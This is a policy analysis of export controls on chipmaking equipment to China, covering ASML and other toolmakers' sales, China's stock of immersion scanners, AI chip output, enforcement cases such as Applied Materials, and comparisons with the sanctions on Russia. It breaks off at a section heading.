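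In 2024 ASML sold $2.98 billion of goods and services to companies that were already restricted, and Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion. The three American firms together sold $786 million. American sales to these companies had fallen by 56% since 2022, while combined Dutch and Japanese sales had more than tripled. That works out to a fall of about $1 billion for the American firms and a rise of at least $2.8 billion for the Dutch and Japanese firms.

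Much of this rise cannot be backfilling. Tokyo Electron's sales totaled only $1.23 billion, so at least $1.6 billion of the rise must have come from ASML, whose main product has no American competitor. The lists of restricted companies also grew. The United States put YMTC, China's largest maker of storage chips, on the Entity List in December 2022, so a Japanese machine sold to YMTC counts as an ordinary sale for most of 2022 and as a sale to a restricted company in 2024, even if the trade itself had not changed.

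The American figures have problems too. Applied Materials supplied data on a different basis from the others. Its figures cover sales to companies listed by November 2024, including sales made before they were listed, but exclude sales to their affiliates. An endnote in the committee's report also says that American sales to companies restricted at the time grew by 16%, while the main text says they fell by 56%. The endnote probably has two definitions swapped, because the rest of the report fits the 56% fall.

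Under its broader definition, the committee counts sales to every company restricted by February 2025, even if the sale came before the listing. Lam and KLA earned 20% of their 2024 revenue from these companies, and ASML and Tokyo Electron earned 19%. Sales to companies already restricted at the time made up 2% of revenue for Lam and KLA and 9% for ASML and Tokyo Electron. The American firms had therefore depended on these customers about as much as their foreign rivals had, but mostly stopped selling to each one when Washington listed it.

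Companies had often bought a great deal of equipment before Washington listed them. Lam's sales to companies already on a list fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024. Its sales to companies that Washington would soon list rose over the same period from roughly $0.4 billion to $3.3 billion, going by the committee's percentages. Several of these later-listed companies, such as SwaySure and Pengxinxu, belong to a network of chip plants around the electronics company Huawei, and the United States listed them only in December 2024. The committee suspects that they had stepped in for companies already under restrictions. It does not accuse Lam of breaking any law.

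The United States was slow to list these buyers, so one American company could sell them nearly as much in a year as ASML and Tokyo Electron together sold to companies that were already restricted. Dutch and Japanese rules that matched the American ones would not have stopped those sales.

In early 2025, ASML's and Tokyo Electron's recorded sales to restricted companies were below the 2024 level, though still above that of 2022. This was despite the December 2024 listings, which forced American firms to drop customers that the two companies could have taken over. A few months of records are not enough to tell whether they had become more careful or were just delivering later in the year.

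### How many immersion machines does China have?

The most detailed count comes from Nicholas Brown, a former American export control official, and Saif Khan, a former White House adviser, at the Center for Technology & Statecraft in Washington. They estimate that Chinese-owned plants imported 343 of ASML's immersion machines between 2012 and the first quarter of 2026. They published their study on 26 September 2026, according to *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备* in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao.

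About 270 of these are NXT:1980i machines, 28 are more advanced and about 45 are older. Accounts of the study disagree about which models the 28 are. Lianhe Zaobao describes them as NXT:2050i and 2100i machines, while Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* lists 22 of the 2050i and six of the 2000i.

The count covers imports, so it includes machines that Chinese plants have since retired or sold abroad. It leaves out foreign-owned plants in China. In *Lithography War*, the pseudonymous lithography veteran @lithos_graphein (2026) puts the number in operation at about 350, which is close to the import count but may not cover quite the same machines.

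More than half of the 343 arrived after 2023. Brown and Khan estimate that Chinese plants bought about 90 NXT:1980i machines in 2024 and 89 in 2025, for more than $13 billion in total. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody can reconstruct these numbers from ASML's published accounts, but they are at least plausible. ASML sold 129 immersion machines worldwide in 2024 and 131 in 2025, and the House committee found from ASML's records that 70% of those sold in 2024 went to China. China's share was 26% in 2022 and 45% in 2023.

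Two much larger numbers often appear in the same discussions. One is 1,400, a count of ASML's machines in China that includes measuring machines and all kinds of lithography. The other is 600, ASML's target for yearly worldwide production of DUV machines, which some reports gave as the number it would install in China by 2025. ASML explained the error in a correction to Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* (2023). The figure came from ASML's China president, who told TMTPost (2023) that the company was aiming for a capacity of 500 to 600 machines a year.

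### What could ninety machines make?

In April 2026, Fedasiuk and Torres tried to estimate how many chips the machines bought in 2024 could produce. They started with the 129 immersion machines that ASML sold worldwide. If 70% went to China, Chinese plants received about 90. Each machine can in theory make at most 2.4 million passes a year, so 90 machines could make about 216 million passes a year.

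They conclude that this is enough for several million 7-nanometre-class wafers a year, but do not state how many hours they expect the machines to run or how many passes each wafer needs. The missing steps fit into one formula:

wafers a year = (machines × 2.4 million × utilisation) / immersion passes per wafer

Utilisation is the share of a machine's theoretical maximum that it achieves in practice. A range of 40 to 80% seems reasonable, but it is an assumption.

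The number of immersion passes per wafer is even less certain. Only the dozen or so critical layers of a 7-nanometre chip, out of about 80, need repeated exposures, and a plant can print many of the others on dry machines. If it uses immersion only for the twelve critical layers and exposes each twice, a wafer needs 24 immersion passes. If it uses immersion for every layer and exposes the critical ones four times, the wafer needs 116. The middle case below assumes three exposures for each critical layer and one for each of 14 other layers, for a total of 50.

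To convert wafers to chips, we assume that each wafer has room for 80 large AI dies. A die is the piece of silicon that holds one chip's circuits, and 80 is about right for dies of 665 square millimetres. The yields of 20% and 40% are estimates for Chinese production.

| | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Immersion passes per wafer | 116 | 50 | 24 |
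| Wafers a year from 90 machines | 0.7 million | 2.6 million | 7.2 million |
| Yield | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Working dies a year | 12 million | 83 million | 231 million |
| Machines needed for 1.6 million working dies | 12 | 2 | 1 |

"Several million wafers" therefore needs fairly favourable assumptions, but is not absurd. More surprisingly, the last row shows that twelve of China's more than 300 machines could print 1.6 million dies, even in the low case. Fedasiuk and Torres report that this was Huawei's target for 2026.

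Using their own method, Brown and Khan estimate more cautiously that one NXT:1980i could support more than 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips a year if the plant has enough of the other equipment it needs. A 910C contains two dies, and about a quarter of the chips fail when the dies are packaged together. After that loss, the low case above gives about 50,000 chips per machine and the middle case about 350,000, so their estimate falls between the two.

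### How many AI chips does China make?

Estimates of how many Ascend chips Huawei would make in 2025 vary widely. The US government believed the number would be no more than 200,000, while press reports implied the equivalent of 250,000 910Cs. The House committee also cites an estimate of 800,000 from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Part of the disagreement may be about where the silicon came from. Fedasiuk and Torres accept a figure of 800,000 for shipments, but say that most of these chips used wafers that TSMC had made in Taiwan before American restrictions cut Huawei off. Those chips are weak evidence of what Chinese plants can do with Dutch scanners.

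The 2026 target of 1.6 million dies would be enough for at most 800,000 two-die chips. SemiAnalysis expected only about 300,000 910Cs if high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI processor, remained scarce. Sales still seem to have grown. According to a Financial Times report that Wrought reposted in a defence forum's *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, Huawei expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. For comparison, the committee cites a forecast that American companies would deploy more than 14 million AI chips in the United States in 2025.

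Yields have probably improved. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports an earlier CSIS estimate that only 20% of SMIC's 7-nanometre AI dies worked fully. In December 2026 the Hindustan Times reported that industry insiders put the figure at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%.

A separate measurement makes the 40% more believable. SemiAnalysis puts SMIC's 7-nanometre process at about 0.14 defects per square centimetre, according to Tom's Hardware, or roughly double the rate of comparable TSMC processes. If defects fall on the wafer at random and any one of them ruins a die, the yield is

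yield = e^(−area × defect density)

For a die of 6.65 square centimetres, this gives a yield of e^(−0.93), or 39%. A die of one square centimetre from the same wafer would have a yield of 87%, so defects reduce the yield of large AI chips more than that of phone chips. SMIC's newest process, which it calls N+3, already makes a working phone processor, but TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) expects the process's yields to be too low for data centre chips.

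All of these estimates are far below the tens of millions of dies that 90 machines could print in the middle case, so most of the scanners must be used for other work. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, and its memory makers need immersion machines too. Advanced plants also need etching and deposition tools, inspection machines, memory and packaging, and any of these can run short first. The number of scanners in China is therefore a poor guide to how many AI chips it makes, though it shows that a shortage of scanners is unlikely to be limiting AI chip production today.

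### Which sales came through the differences?

A Dutch machine in a Chinese plant is evidence of leakage only if stricter American rules would have kept it out. The committee's figures allow a rough division of the $38 billion spent in 2024.

| Sales in 2024 | Amount | How far the rules differed |
|---|---|---|
| ASML and Tokyo Electron to companies already restricted | $4.2 billion | Allowed by the Netherlands or Japan; an American firm would often have needed a licence |
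| American firms to companies already restricted | $0.8 billion | Licensed by the United States, or in need of no licence |
| All five firms to everyone else | $33 billion | Mostly allowed by all three governments |

The $4.2 billion overstates leakage because American officials might have approved some of the same sales. Between 2021 and 2024, two toolmakers applied for 262 American licences to supply SMIC or its affiliates. Officials approved 149 and refused 27. The rest were still pending or had been returned without a decision. The licences were probably for less advanced equipment, and the records do not show their value. But Washington might well have allowed an American firm to make a sale that a Dutch firm made to one of SMIC's older plants.

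The figure is too low because American rules also cover advanced plants whose owners are on no list. The main example is CXMT, China's leading maker of working-memory chips. Under the committee's definition, CXMT was not restricted until the Pentagon listed it in January 2025, so the $33 billion includes Dutch and Japanese sales to its advanced plants in 2024. The figures also leave out ASM International, Screen and other toolmakers beyond the largest five.

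McGuire (2025), of the Council on Foreign Relations, told Congress that the Netherlands and Japan had not fully matched American controls on these advanced plants. The committee's figures support that and suggest the gap was worth a few billion dollars a year. That is a serious amount because these plants matter most for AI and weapons, but it is a small part of what China bought.

Chinese purchases of the NXT:1980i are harder to blame on the Dutch. Ball (2025), testifying for the Foundation for American Innovation, called immersion lithography perhaps the best example of weak controls caused by a lack of harmonisation, since the Dutch still let certain Chinese firms buy the 1980i for older chips. But the American rule for this machine also covered only advanced plants, whereas the Dutch required a licence for every sale from September 2024. If purchases were spread evenly over 2024, about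 60 machines arrived that year before the Dutch requirement and 30 after it. Adding those 30 to the 89 from 2025 gives roughly 120 sales that Dutch officials approved, most of which American rules probably did not forbid.

The Dutch could have refused these exports, and they have not published how they decide which plants may receive a machine. But two governments with identical rules modelled on the American ones would have allowed most of them.

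Brown and Khan warn that, after a sale, a plant can upgrade an older production line, move a scanner to a restricted plant, or send half-finished wafers to another plant for the difficult steps. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* describes two buildings joined by a bridge that carries wafers. One makes advanced chips and is on the Entity List, while the other officially makes older chips and can import equipment freely. SemiAnalysis also estimated that Huawei's network of plants would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment. The CSIS study reported by Wccftech found that several of these plants had bought their etching, deposition and inspection tools legally. The rules allowed purchases through an unlisted company, although moving a machine in breach of its licence would be illegal diversion.

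### Buying early

Every row of the table includes some equipment that Chinese plants bought earlier than they otherwise would have. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, published in November 2024, gives this as the most likely reason Chinese orders grew while the rules were tightening. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM International both told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought. CSIS takes this to mean that many machines had not yet been installed. A Lam executive described similar stockpiling a month later.

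The eleven months between the American and Dutch rules let China buy more of ASML's better immersion machines, but no more than 28, because that is all Chinese-owned plants have. Once the plants could no longer buy the better models, they turned to the 1980i, and their orders for it nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024.

Chinese companies bought almost as many machines in 2025 as in 2024. If they had only been trying to beat the Dutch deadline of September 2024, purchases should have dropped afterwards. They may also have been preparing for a complete ban, which American politicians were already discussing, or they may have needed the machines for new plants.

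China's share of ASML's machine sales fell from 41% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, then to 19% and 14% in the first two quarters of 2026. ASML had expected about 20% for the year. Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026) links the earlier surge to the backlog of old orders. Stockpiling and backlog are hard to separate because customers who fear a ban also order early and join the queue.

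By a rough calculation, China would have received about 68 immersion machines in 2024 and 2025 combined if it had kept its 2022 share of 26%. Brown and Khan count 179, or about 111 more. The difference includes early buying, late deliveries and real growth in Chinese chipmaking, and nobody has worked out how much each contributed. To the extent that it was early buying, China will need fewer new machines for the next few years, and a ban that starts now will take longer to have an effect.

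### Did foreign rivals take American business?

CSIS added up the Chinese revenue of Applied Materials, Lam and KLA from their financial reports and found that it grew faster than their revenue in the rest of the world in every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figure is partly an estimate. This suggests that Dutch and Japanese firms did not replace American ones on a large scale, which should have hurt the American firms' business in China. Chinese revenue also broadly outgrew revenue elsewhere at the Dutch firm ASML and the Japanese firms Tokyo Electron and Advantest.

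This is good evidence against the claim that the controls had ruined American toolmakers in China by 2024. It is weaker evidence against backfilling, because a company can grow quickly in a booming market and still lose share to a competitor. Total revenue also combines sales to restricted and unrestricted customers. Lam could lose a listed customer to Tokyo Electron and more than replace the lost revenue by selling to an unlisted one, and its records for 2024 are consistent with that.

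According to the committee's figures, Tokyo Electron, the largest Japanese toolmaker, sold $1.23 billion of equipment in 2024 to Chinese companies that were already restricted, about 3% of what the five firms sold in China. That is the most it can have gained that year from backfilling at these customers, as when a listed plant that can no longer buy an American etching machine turns to Tokyo Electron. The actual gain was probably hundreds of millions of dollars, because some of the sales were of tracks, which no major American firm makes, and some would have gone to Tokyo Electron without any controls. Backfilling on this scale made little difference to China's total supply of equipment, though it may have mattered a great deal to a plant that lacked one particular machine.

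Trade statistics can make backfilling look much larger than it was. In 2016 the American firms' sales to China were about 1.1 times the value of the equipment exported from the United States to China. By 2024 the ratio was 3.1, because the firms were shipping more from factories abroad. Industry sources told CSIS that the firms began doing this partly to avoid, legally, controls that applied only to goods leaving the United States. KLA's chief executive said in 2020 that a new rule would affect the machines the company made in California, but that he did not expect it to affect those from Israel and Singapore.

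The trend continued in 2025. *China Loads Up On US Chip Tools Via Southeast Asia*, a repost of a Nikkei Asia analysis, reports that China's equipment imports reached $5.7 billion from Singapore and $3.4 billion from Malaysia that year, while direct imports from the United States fell to their lowest in eight years. Many of the machines came from American companies, so someone looking only at customs data could wrongly conclude that Asian competitors had pushed the Americans out.

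Chinese toolmakers have also taken some of the business. CSIS put their share of China's equipment purchases in 2023 at 9.6%, while the brokerage Bernstein put it nearer 15%. Bernstein's estimates rise from 16% in 2024 to 21% in 2025, according to CNA's *China’s home-grown DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say*. In 2025 Chinese supply grew by 67% in deposition and 37% in dry etching, where American firms are especially strong. Some of the orders that American firms lost after 2022 may therefore have gone to NAURA and AMEC instead of Tokyo Electron, and no change in Dutch or Japanese rules would have prevented that.

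## What leaks when the rules match but enforcement does not?

Most of the Chinese purchases counted so far were legal, and the producing countries could stop many of them by adopting the same rules. Some machines, parts and technical files would still reach prohibited buyers, because rules have little effect unless someone detects violations.

Suppose countries A, B and C all refuse to sell a machine to a certain buyer, which then tries to get 30 through middlemen. Officials in A and B catch 90% of these orders, while officials in C catch half. If the buyer places ten orders in each country, it gets seven machines, five of them from C. Once it notices that more of its orders succeed in C, it will place all 30 there and get 15. If A then raised its catch rate to 99%, the buyer would still get 15. This is a good argument for the "equivalent enforcement standards" that Just Security's *It Takes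 More Than Two to Tango* asks of American allies.

### How restricted goods reach forbidden buyers

Anyone who wants to divert a machine needs a buyer whom the seller and the licensing officials will accept. The buyer may be a front company, which exists only to place orders for someone else, or a real business that is not itself listed, such as a new affiliate of a listed company. Sometimes the goods go first to a third country, where a trader resells them and the original exporter loses track of them.

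In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for the fiscal year 2025. The servers contained advanced chips. Data centres worldwide order such servers in large numbers, so a big order from a little-known company may not look strange.

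Goods can also change hands after they arrive lawfully. The Shanghai subsidiary of Exyte, a German engineering company that helps build chip plants, caused the transfer of more than 800 items within China to SMIC's Beijing company, which is on the American Entity List (Mondaq, *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape*, 2026). The items, worth about $2.85 million, included flowmeters, pressure transmitters and voltage protectors. A chip plant cannot open without such parts, even though they are not chokepoints, and American rules require a licence to transfer them to a listed company.

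Moving equipment between two plants of the same owner is harder to detect because it involves no sale or customs declaration. The equipment may only have to cross a bridge, such as the one that joins a listed Chinese plant to its unlisted neighbour.

### Who checks, and how often?

Enforcement starts with the exporter, who has to classify the product by working out whether it meets the thresholds on a control list. Toshiba Machine lied at this stage, but officials can also misclassify products. In 2020 Tokyo police arrested three executives of Ohkawara Kakohki, a Japanese maker of spray dryers, for exporting machines without a licence. Prosecutors dropped the case in 2021 because they could not show that the dryers met the threshold. By then one of the three had died of cancer. The Tokyo High Court ruled in 2025 that the investigation had been unlawful. Such a failure probably makes police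 and prosecutors more hesitant to pursue other technical cases.

The exporter also has to check the buyer against the lists of restricted companies and, if necessary, apply for a licence. Customs officers can stop the goods at the border. After delivery, officials may visit the buyer to see whether the machine is where it should be. If something is wrong, investigators build a case, which can end in a warning letter, a fine, a ban on exporting or a prison sentence.

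BIS publishes figures for most of these steps. In fiscal year 2025 it detained 705 shipments and seized 232. It completed 1,840 visits to buyers in 73 countries, but only 54 before the goods had left. Officials at American embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of the visits. Only 25 enforcement officials were stationed overseas in July 2026, according to testimony by the head of the bureau (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). To match the number of visits that embassy and consulate officials made in 2025, each of the 25 would have to make about 65 a year, covering all kinds of controlled goods.

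BIS investigations also led to 65 criminal convictions that year. These included cases involving guns for Mexico, aircraft parts for Venezuela, and toxins for China, so the total is a poor measure of how well the United States enforces its export controls on chipmaking equipment.

Totals for fines can also mislead, because a few big cases can account for most of the money. BIS puts its civil and criminal penalties at about $324 million in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. But Cadence, an American maker of chip design software, accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties. Kessler told Congress that civil penalties in 2026 had already doubled the 2025 total, and the Applied Materials settlement alone was large enough to do that. Big cases may deter other companies from breaking the rules, but they do not show that officials are catching a larger share of violations.

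The American enforcement unit had a budget of $87 million in fiscal year 2025, according to *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters 2026), testimony by the official in charge of it. The budget rose to $122 million the next year, and the administration has asked for $301 million for 2027, which would pay for 669 positions instead of 299 and for 65 officials overseas. Kessler said the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger", but the request would only slightly more than double its staff. The right staffing level is hard to determine. GAO, the congressional auditor, found that BIS as a whole had grown from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024 without a long-term workforce plan.

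More inspectors also cannot make up for companies not knowing the rules. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) warns that the American government has slowed its training and outreach for exporters while raising fines.

A fair comparison with other producing countries would need comparable figures from the Netherlands, Japan, Germany and South Korea, but each government divides the work differently among ministries, customs and police. In the Netherlands, customs officers and the foreign ministry assess licence applications together. *Doorvoer strategische goederen*, an official Dutch paper on strategic goods passing through the country, concludes that the Dutch carry out the required checks, but that nobody can properly establish how far these prevent misuse in other countries. The American figures have the same weakness, since nobody knows how many diversions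 the 1,840 visits prevented.

A visit also achieves little if the government does not act on what it learns. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that American officials visited Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, in 2025 over a suspected diversion of chips, and then opened a criminal investigation. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that several agencies had wanted to put the company on a list of suspected smugglers, and he blamed the Commerce Department for not listing it. President Trump suggested that Commerce had held back to avoid a rift with China, according to The National's *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule* (2026). If even the strictest government sometimes holds back for diplomatic reasons, its allies have less reason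 to believe that a common rule will bind everyone.

### Applied Materials and the Korean route

The largest recent case involving chipmaking equipment concerned Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, and did not depend on smugglers or front companies. Between 2016 and September 2020, the company sold SMIC about $1.4 billion of equipment without needing a licence, according to Mondaq's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action*. On 25 September 2020, BIS told the company that it would need a licence for certain sales to SMIC. In December, BIS put SMIC on the Entity List.

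Applied Materials then set up what it called a "dual build" process for its ion implanters, the machines that shoot charged atoms into silicon. Workers in Massachusetts began building each machine. The company shipped it unfinished, along with nearly all the missing parts, to its South Korean subsidiary, which completed and tested it and sent it to SMIC. Applied Materials reasoned that the work in South Korea had made the implanter a foreign product, not subject to American licence requirements.

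BIS disagreed, finding that a machine whose production began in the United States remains American if workers abroad finish it with parts also from the United States. Applied Materials had relied on "substantial transformation", which customs officers use to decide where a product comes from. Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* reports that BIS pointed out that this phrase appears nowhere in the American export regulations. BIS counted 56 violations between November 2020 and July 2022.

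In February 2026 Applied Materials and its subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the goods and the most the law allows. The company also has to carry out audits, and BIS (2026) says the managers responsible for the shipments no longer work there. BIS imposed a three-year export ban but suspended it on the condition that Applied Materials pays and completes the audits.

BIS also quoted internal messages in which staff worried that SMIC would turn to competitors if a licence came late or not at all. Toshiba Machine had used the same excuse forty years earlier. Companies have more reason to look for a way around their own government's rules when they expect foreign rivals to make the sale anyway, so matching rules would weaken that temptation. A South Korean licence requirement for these sales would also have given Korean officials a reason to examine the machines.

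Is a fine of twice the value enough? Let m be the profit on a sale as a share of its price, and p the chance that officials will catch and fine the company. An illegal sale then pays on average if

m > 2p

If the company makes a profit of, for example, 30%, it can expect to gain from the sale unless the chance of punishment is above 15%. Delay weakens the threat further. Applied Materials paid its penalty more than three and a half years after the last violation. The formula leaves out prison, lost reputation and a ban on exports, and a large toolmaker probably fears the ban most.

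Peters argues that the present maximum fine is too low to deter, and compares it with American arms export law, which allows fines of up to about $1.2 million for each unlawful transaction. Copying that limit would raise the maximum for cheap components, but not for most chipmaking equipment. For a machine that costs $2 million, the present maximum is already $4 million, twice the machine's value.

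Exyte paid $1.5 million for its transfers to SMIC. The maximum was more than $5 million, and Exyte paid less partly because it had reported itself. Reducing fines for companies that come forward makes sense when there are few inspectors. In April 2026, BIS settled with another equipment maker, Coastal PVA Technology. According to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles With Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer That Exported EAR99 Technology* (2026), Coastal had sold listed Chinese companies goods that were not on any control list.

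BIS also reached a $36 million settlement in a case involving Bosch, over microelectronics and car software that went to a listed company. Bosch and Exyte are both German, but the penalties came from US authorities. German authorities may not have had a case to bring, because Germany has no equivalent of the Entity List.

### Files instead of machines

In the Netherlands, the most prominent recent case connected to the chip equipment industry involved technical knowledge. In July 2025 a Rotterdam court sentenced a 43-year-old Russian to three years in prison for passing sensitive information from ASML and another technology company to someone in Russia (Euronews, 2025). He had shared files on chip manufacturing over the internet between January 2023 and August 2024, according to Duane Morris' *Netherlands* (2025). The court acquitted him of carrying similar files to Russia on USB sticks.

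South Korean courts have also jailed former employees of Semes, Samsung's toolmaking subsidiary, for passing technology for wafer-cleaning machines to China. Customs officers could not have stopped the Rotterdam files, which never passed a border post. Companies have to limit who can open such files and notice when someone copies them, and prosecutors need a law that covers the transfer. The Dutch court relied on sanctions against Russia. The European Union has no comparable general ban on technical help for China's chip industry, so the same conduct with a Chinese recipient might have been harder to prosecute as a breach of export rules.

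### The rule on affiliates

Restricting companies by name encourages the creation of new ones that are not on the list. The United States wrote its September 2025 affiliates rule to solve this problem by also restricting companies at least half owned by listed firms. The rule would require exporters to find out who owns their customers, but it is now suspended, so BIS has to name each subsidiary it wants to restrict.

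The rule adds together the stakes of listed companies, so it covers a firm owned 30% by one and 20% by another, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains. The restriction also passes down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owns half of firm X, and X owns half of firm Y, the rule covers Y, even though the listed company's indirect share of Y is only a quarter.

The affiliates rule is based on ownership, so it would not restrict a plant in which a listed company held a 49% stake, even if that company chose the plant's managers. The rule also does not cover a listed company's sister companies. Pengxinwei, a plant in Huawei's network, has been on the Entity List since December 2022. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, the same Shenzhen state investment company owns Pengxinwei and two of the chipmakers that Washington listed two years later, SwaySure and Pengxinxu.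 Pengxinwei did not own them, so its listing would not have restricted them even if the affiliates rule had already existed. The committee also points out that Chinese companies can help each other evade controls without any corporate link.

The rule would still slow evasion, because finding a new owner whom a listed company can trust takes more work than setting up a subsidiary. But the rule was in force for only about six weeks before BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended it, so there has been little chance to observe this effect.

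In November 2026, a day before the restrictions would have returned, BIS extended the year-long suspension into January 2027. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports that BIS neither repealed nor changed the rule, and left the public comments on it for later. Unless BIS acts again, the restrictions will return when the extension ends. Crowell & Moring note that BIS gave no substantive reason for the extension, though it ends on the same day as the trade truce with China.

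Meanwhile, an unlisted subsidiary of a listed chipmaker can buy American equipment without the licence its parent would need, unless its plant makes advanced chips or another control applies. Fourteen months' warning of the rule has given exporters time to prepare and Chinese companies time to rearrange their shareholdings.

### What happened when a large coalition cut off Russia

Russia since 2022 is the fullest test of what near-identical controls can achieve. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, more than thirty governments restricted sales of largely the same chips, electronics and machine tools to Russia. They included the United States, the EU members, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so the controls covered nearly all the leading makers of these goods. Direct exports from these countries to Russia fell steeply.

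Some Western exports to Russia were rerouted through neighbouring countries after the invasion of Ukraine. In *The Eurasian Roundabout* (2023), the economists Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov examined monthly Western exports to Russia's neighbours, product by product. They compared sanctioned goods with other goods, because Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan might simply have been buying more of everything. Exports to these countries rose after the invasion, and rose more for sanctioned goods, as one would expect if traders were sending some of them on to Russia. But the extra trade was small compared with the fall in direct exports to Russia.

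Import records suggest that Russia found other routes and suppliers for the goods it needed most. In January 2024, the Kyiv School of Economics and an international working group on sanctions estimated from Russian trade data that imports of the goods most important to Russian weapons makers were only about 10% lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the sanctions. Imports of a broader group of critical components were down by nearly 30%. Many of the goods came through China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, including products of companies based in coalition countries.

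Chinese makers replaced much of the machine tool supply that Western makers had cut off. China's monthly exports of computer-controlled machine tools to Russia rose about tenfold between February 2022 and July 2023, according to Chinese customs figures analysed by the Financial Times. Better enforcement in Germany or Japan could have stopped German and Japanese machines from reaching Russia through traders, but it could not have stopped a Chinese company from selling its own lathes. The two kinds of trade are easy to confuse in a total for Russian imports.

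Some buyers still wanted Western precision. BIS lists a 33-month prison sentence, imposed in November 2024, for conspiring to launder money in connection with a jig grinder for Russia. Jig grinders finish holes and surfaces to extremely fine tolerances, and Chinese models may not have been good enough.

Russia also had to pay more. The Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies found that prices of Chinese exports to Russia of goods under Western controls rose by 87% on average between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for the same kinds of goods sold to other buyers. Import figures measure spending rather than quantity. If the 87% rise had applied to the weapons makers' goods in the Kyiv study, a 10% fall in spending would have meant that the quantity fell by about half. The two studies cover different goods and periods, so this is only an illustration. But Russia certainly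 got less than its import bill suggests, which shows that sanctions can do real damage without stopping a trade.

It also cost governments money. GAO found that about 60% of the increase in BIS's funding over twelve years came in 2022 and 2023, and that BIS used much of it to strengthen controls after the invasion.

### How far does the Russian experience apply to chipmaking equipment?

Most of this applies to machine tools headed to China, because they are just as easy to hide and resell. Chinese companies can also buy from Chinese makers, as Russian companies did, though they would still have trouble replacing the most precise foreign models.

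An immersion scanner is much harder to divert. ASML sells few of them, to a small group of customers it knows well, and a front company with no chip plant would have trouble explaining why it wanted one. The buyer also needs the maker's engineers to install and maintain the machine, so a stolen scanner could soon become useless. Chinese-owned plants have imported about 343 of these scanners. If the Chinese government allowed it, BIS could visit each one once a year with less than a fifth as many visits as it already makes worldwide.

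When Western toolmakers stopped selling to Russia, Russian factories turned to Chinese machines. China also has no comparable outside supplier for the most advanced lithography machines, and its own first immersion scanners are not yet a substitute for ASML's. A coalition that stops its firms from selling scanners to China would therefore achieve more than the coalition against Russia did with its ban on lathes.

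A toolmaker's close contact with its customers helps enforcement only if the toolmaker wants to comply. Applied Materials, for example, knew exactly where its implanters were going. A plant can also start making more advanced chips than it declared without moving any machines, and the toolmaker's service engineers are the outsiders most likely to notice. A ban on servicing, such as the American one, therefore also removes some of the people who could report what a plant is doing. ASML still has engineers in China and a repair centre in Beijing. The House Select Committee on the CCP wants toolmakers to inspect their customers' plants and to fit some machines with location trackers. A tracker would show that a scanner had been moved to another city, but not that the chips it prints had changed.

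Smaller chipmaking equipment, such as etching and deposition machines, is easier to divert than a scanner but harder than a lathe. These machines are easier to move than scanners, several firms make them, and used ones come on the market when a plant closes or upgrades. Spare parts are easier still to divert, since a valve or a circuit board fits in a parcel and may have many lawful uses. The trade in parts and files is much more like the Russian trade in chips, and both would keep leaking steadily even if the producing countries agreed on every rule.

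## Can the United States impose a common standard on its allies?

The producing countries are far from agreeing on every rule, but the United States can sometimes act without their agreement. It applies its own export rules to some foreign-made goods because they contain American parts or were made with American technology. The MATCH Act would use these powers against any ally that did not adopt controls like the American ones within a few months.

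### Counting the American parts

The de minimis rule takes its name from a Latin phrase about trifles. It applies American export rules to a foreign product if more than a set share of its value is American. To find the share, the exporter lists the American parts and software in the product and keeps only the controlled ones, meaning those that would need an American licence if someone sent them to the same buyer separately. The exporter then adds up their value and divides by the price of the whole product:

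share = value of controlled American content / price of the product

For most goods going to China, the threshold is 25%.

Suppose ASML sells a Chinese plant an immersion scanner for $60 million, including a $6 million light source from Cymer's factory in California and $3 million of other controlled American parts. The American share is 9 / 60, or 15%, so the rule does not apply and the Dutch government decides whether to allow the sale. ASML owns Cymer, but the light source still counts as American because the rule depends on where a part comes from.

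The threshold mattered during Donald Trump's first term, when ASML had a Chinese order for an EUV machine. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an article in the opinion newsletter amuse on X, the machine contained too little American content for Washington to block the sale. American officials instead showed the Dutch government an intelligence assessment. The Dutch export licence lapsed, and ASML never shipped the machine.

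Washington can also lower the threshold. Reuters' *Dutch lawmakers question new US export restrictions on ASML chip machine* (2023) reported that the October 2023 rule set it at zero for certain ASML scanners, so the light source alone puts the $60 million scanner under American rules. The Dutch trade minister at the time told parliament that the cabinet did not oppose the rule but wanted a more European approach. Her successor has been much more concerned about the MATCH Act.

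### Tracing American technology

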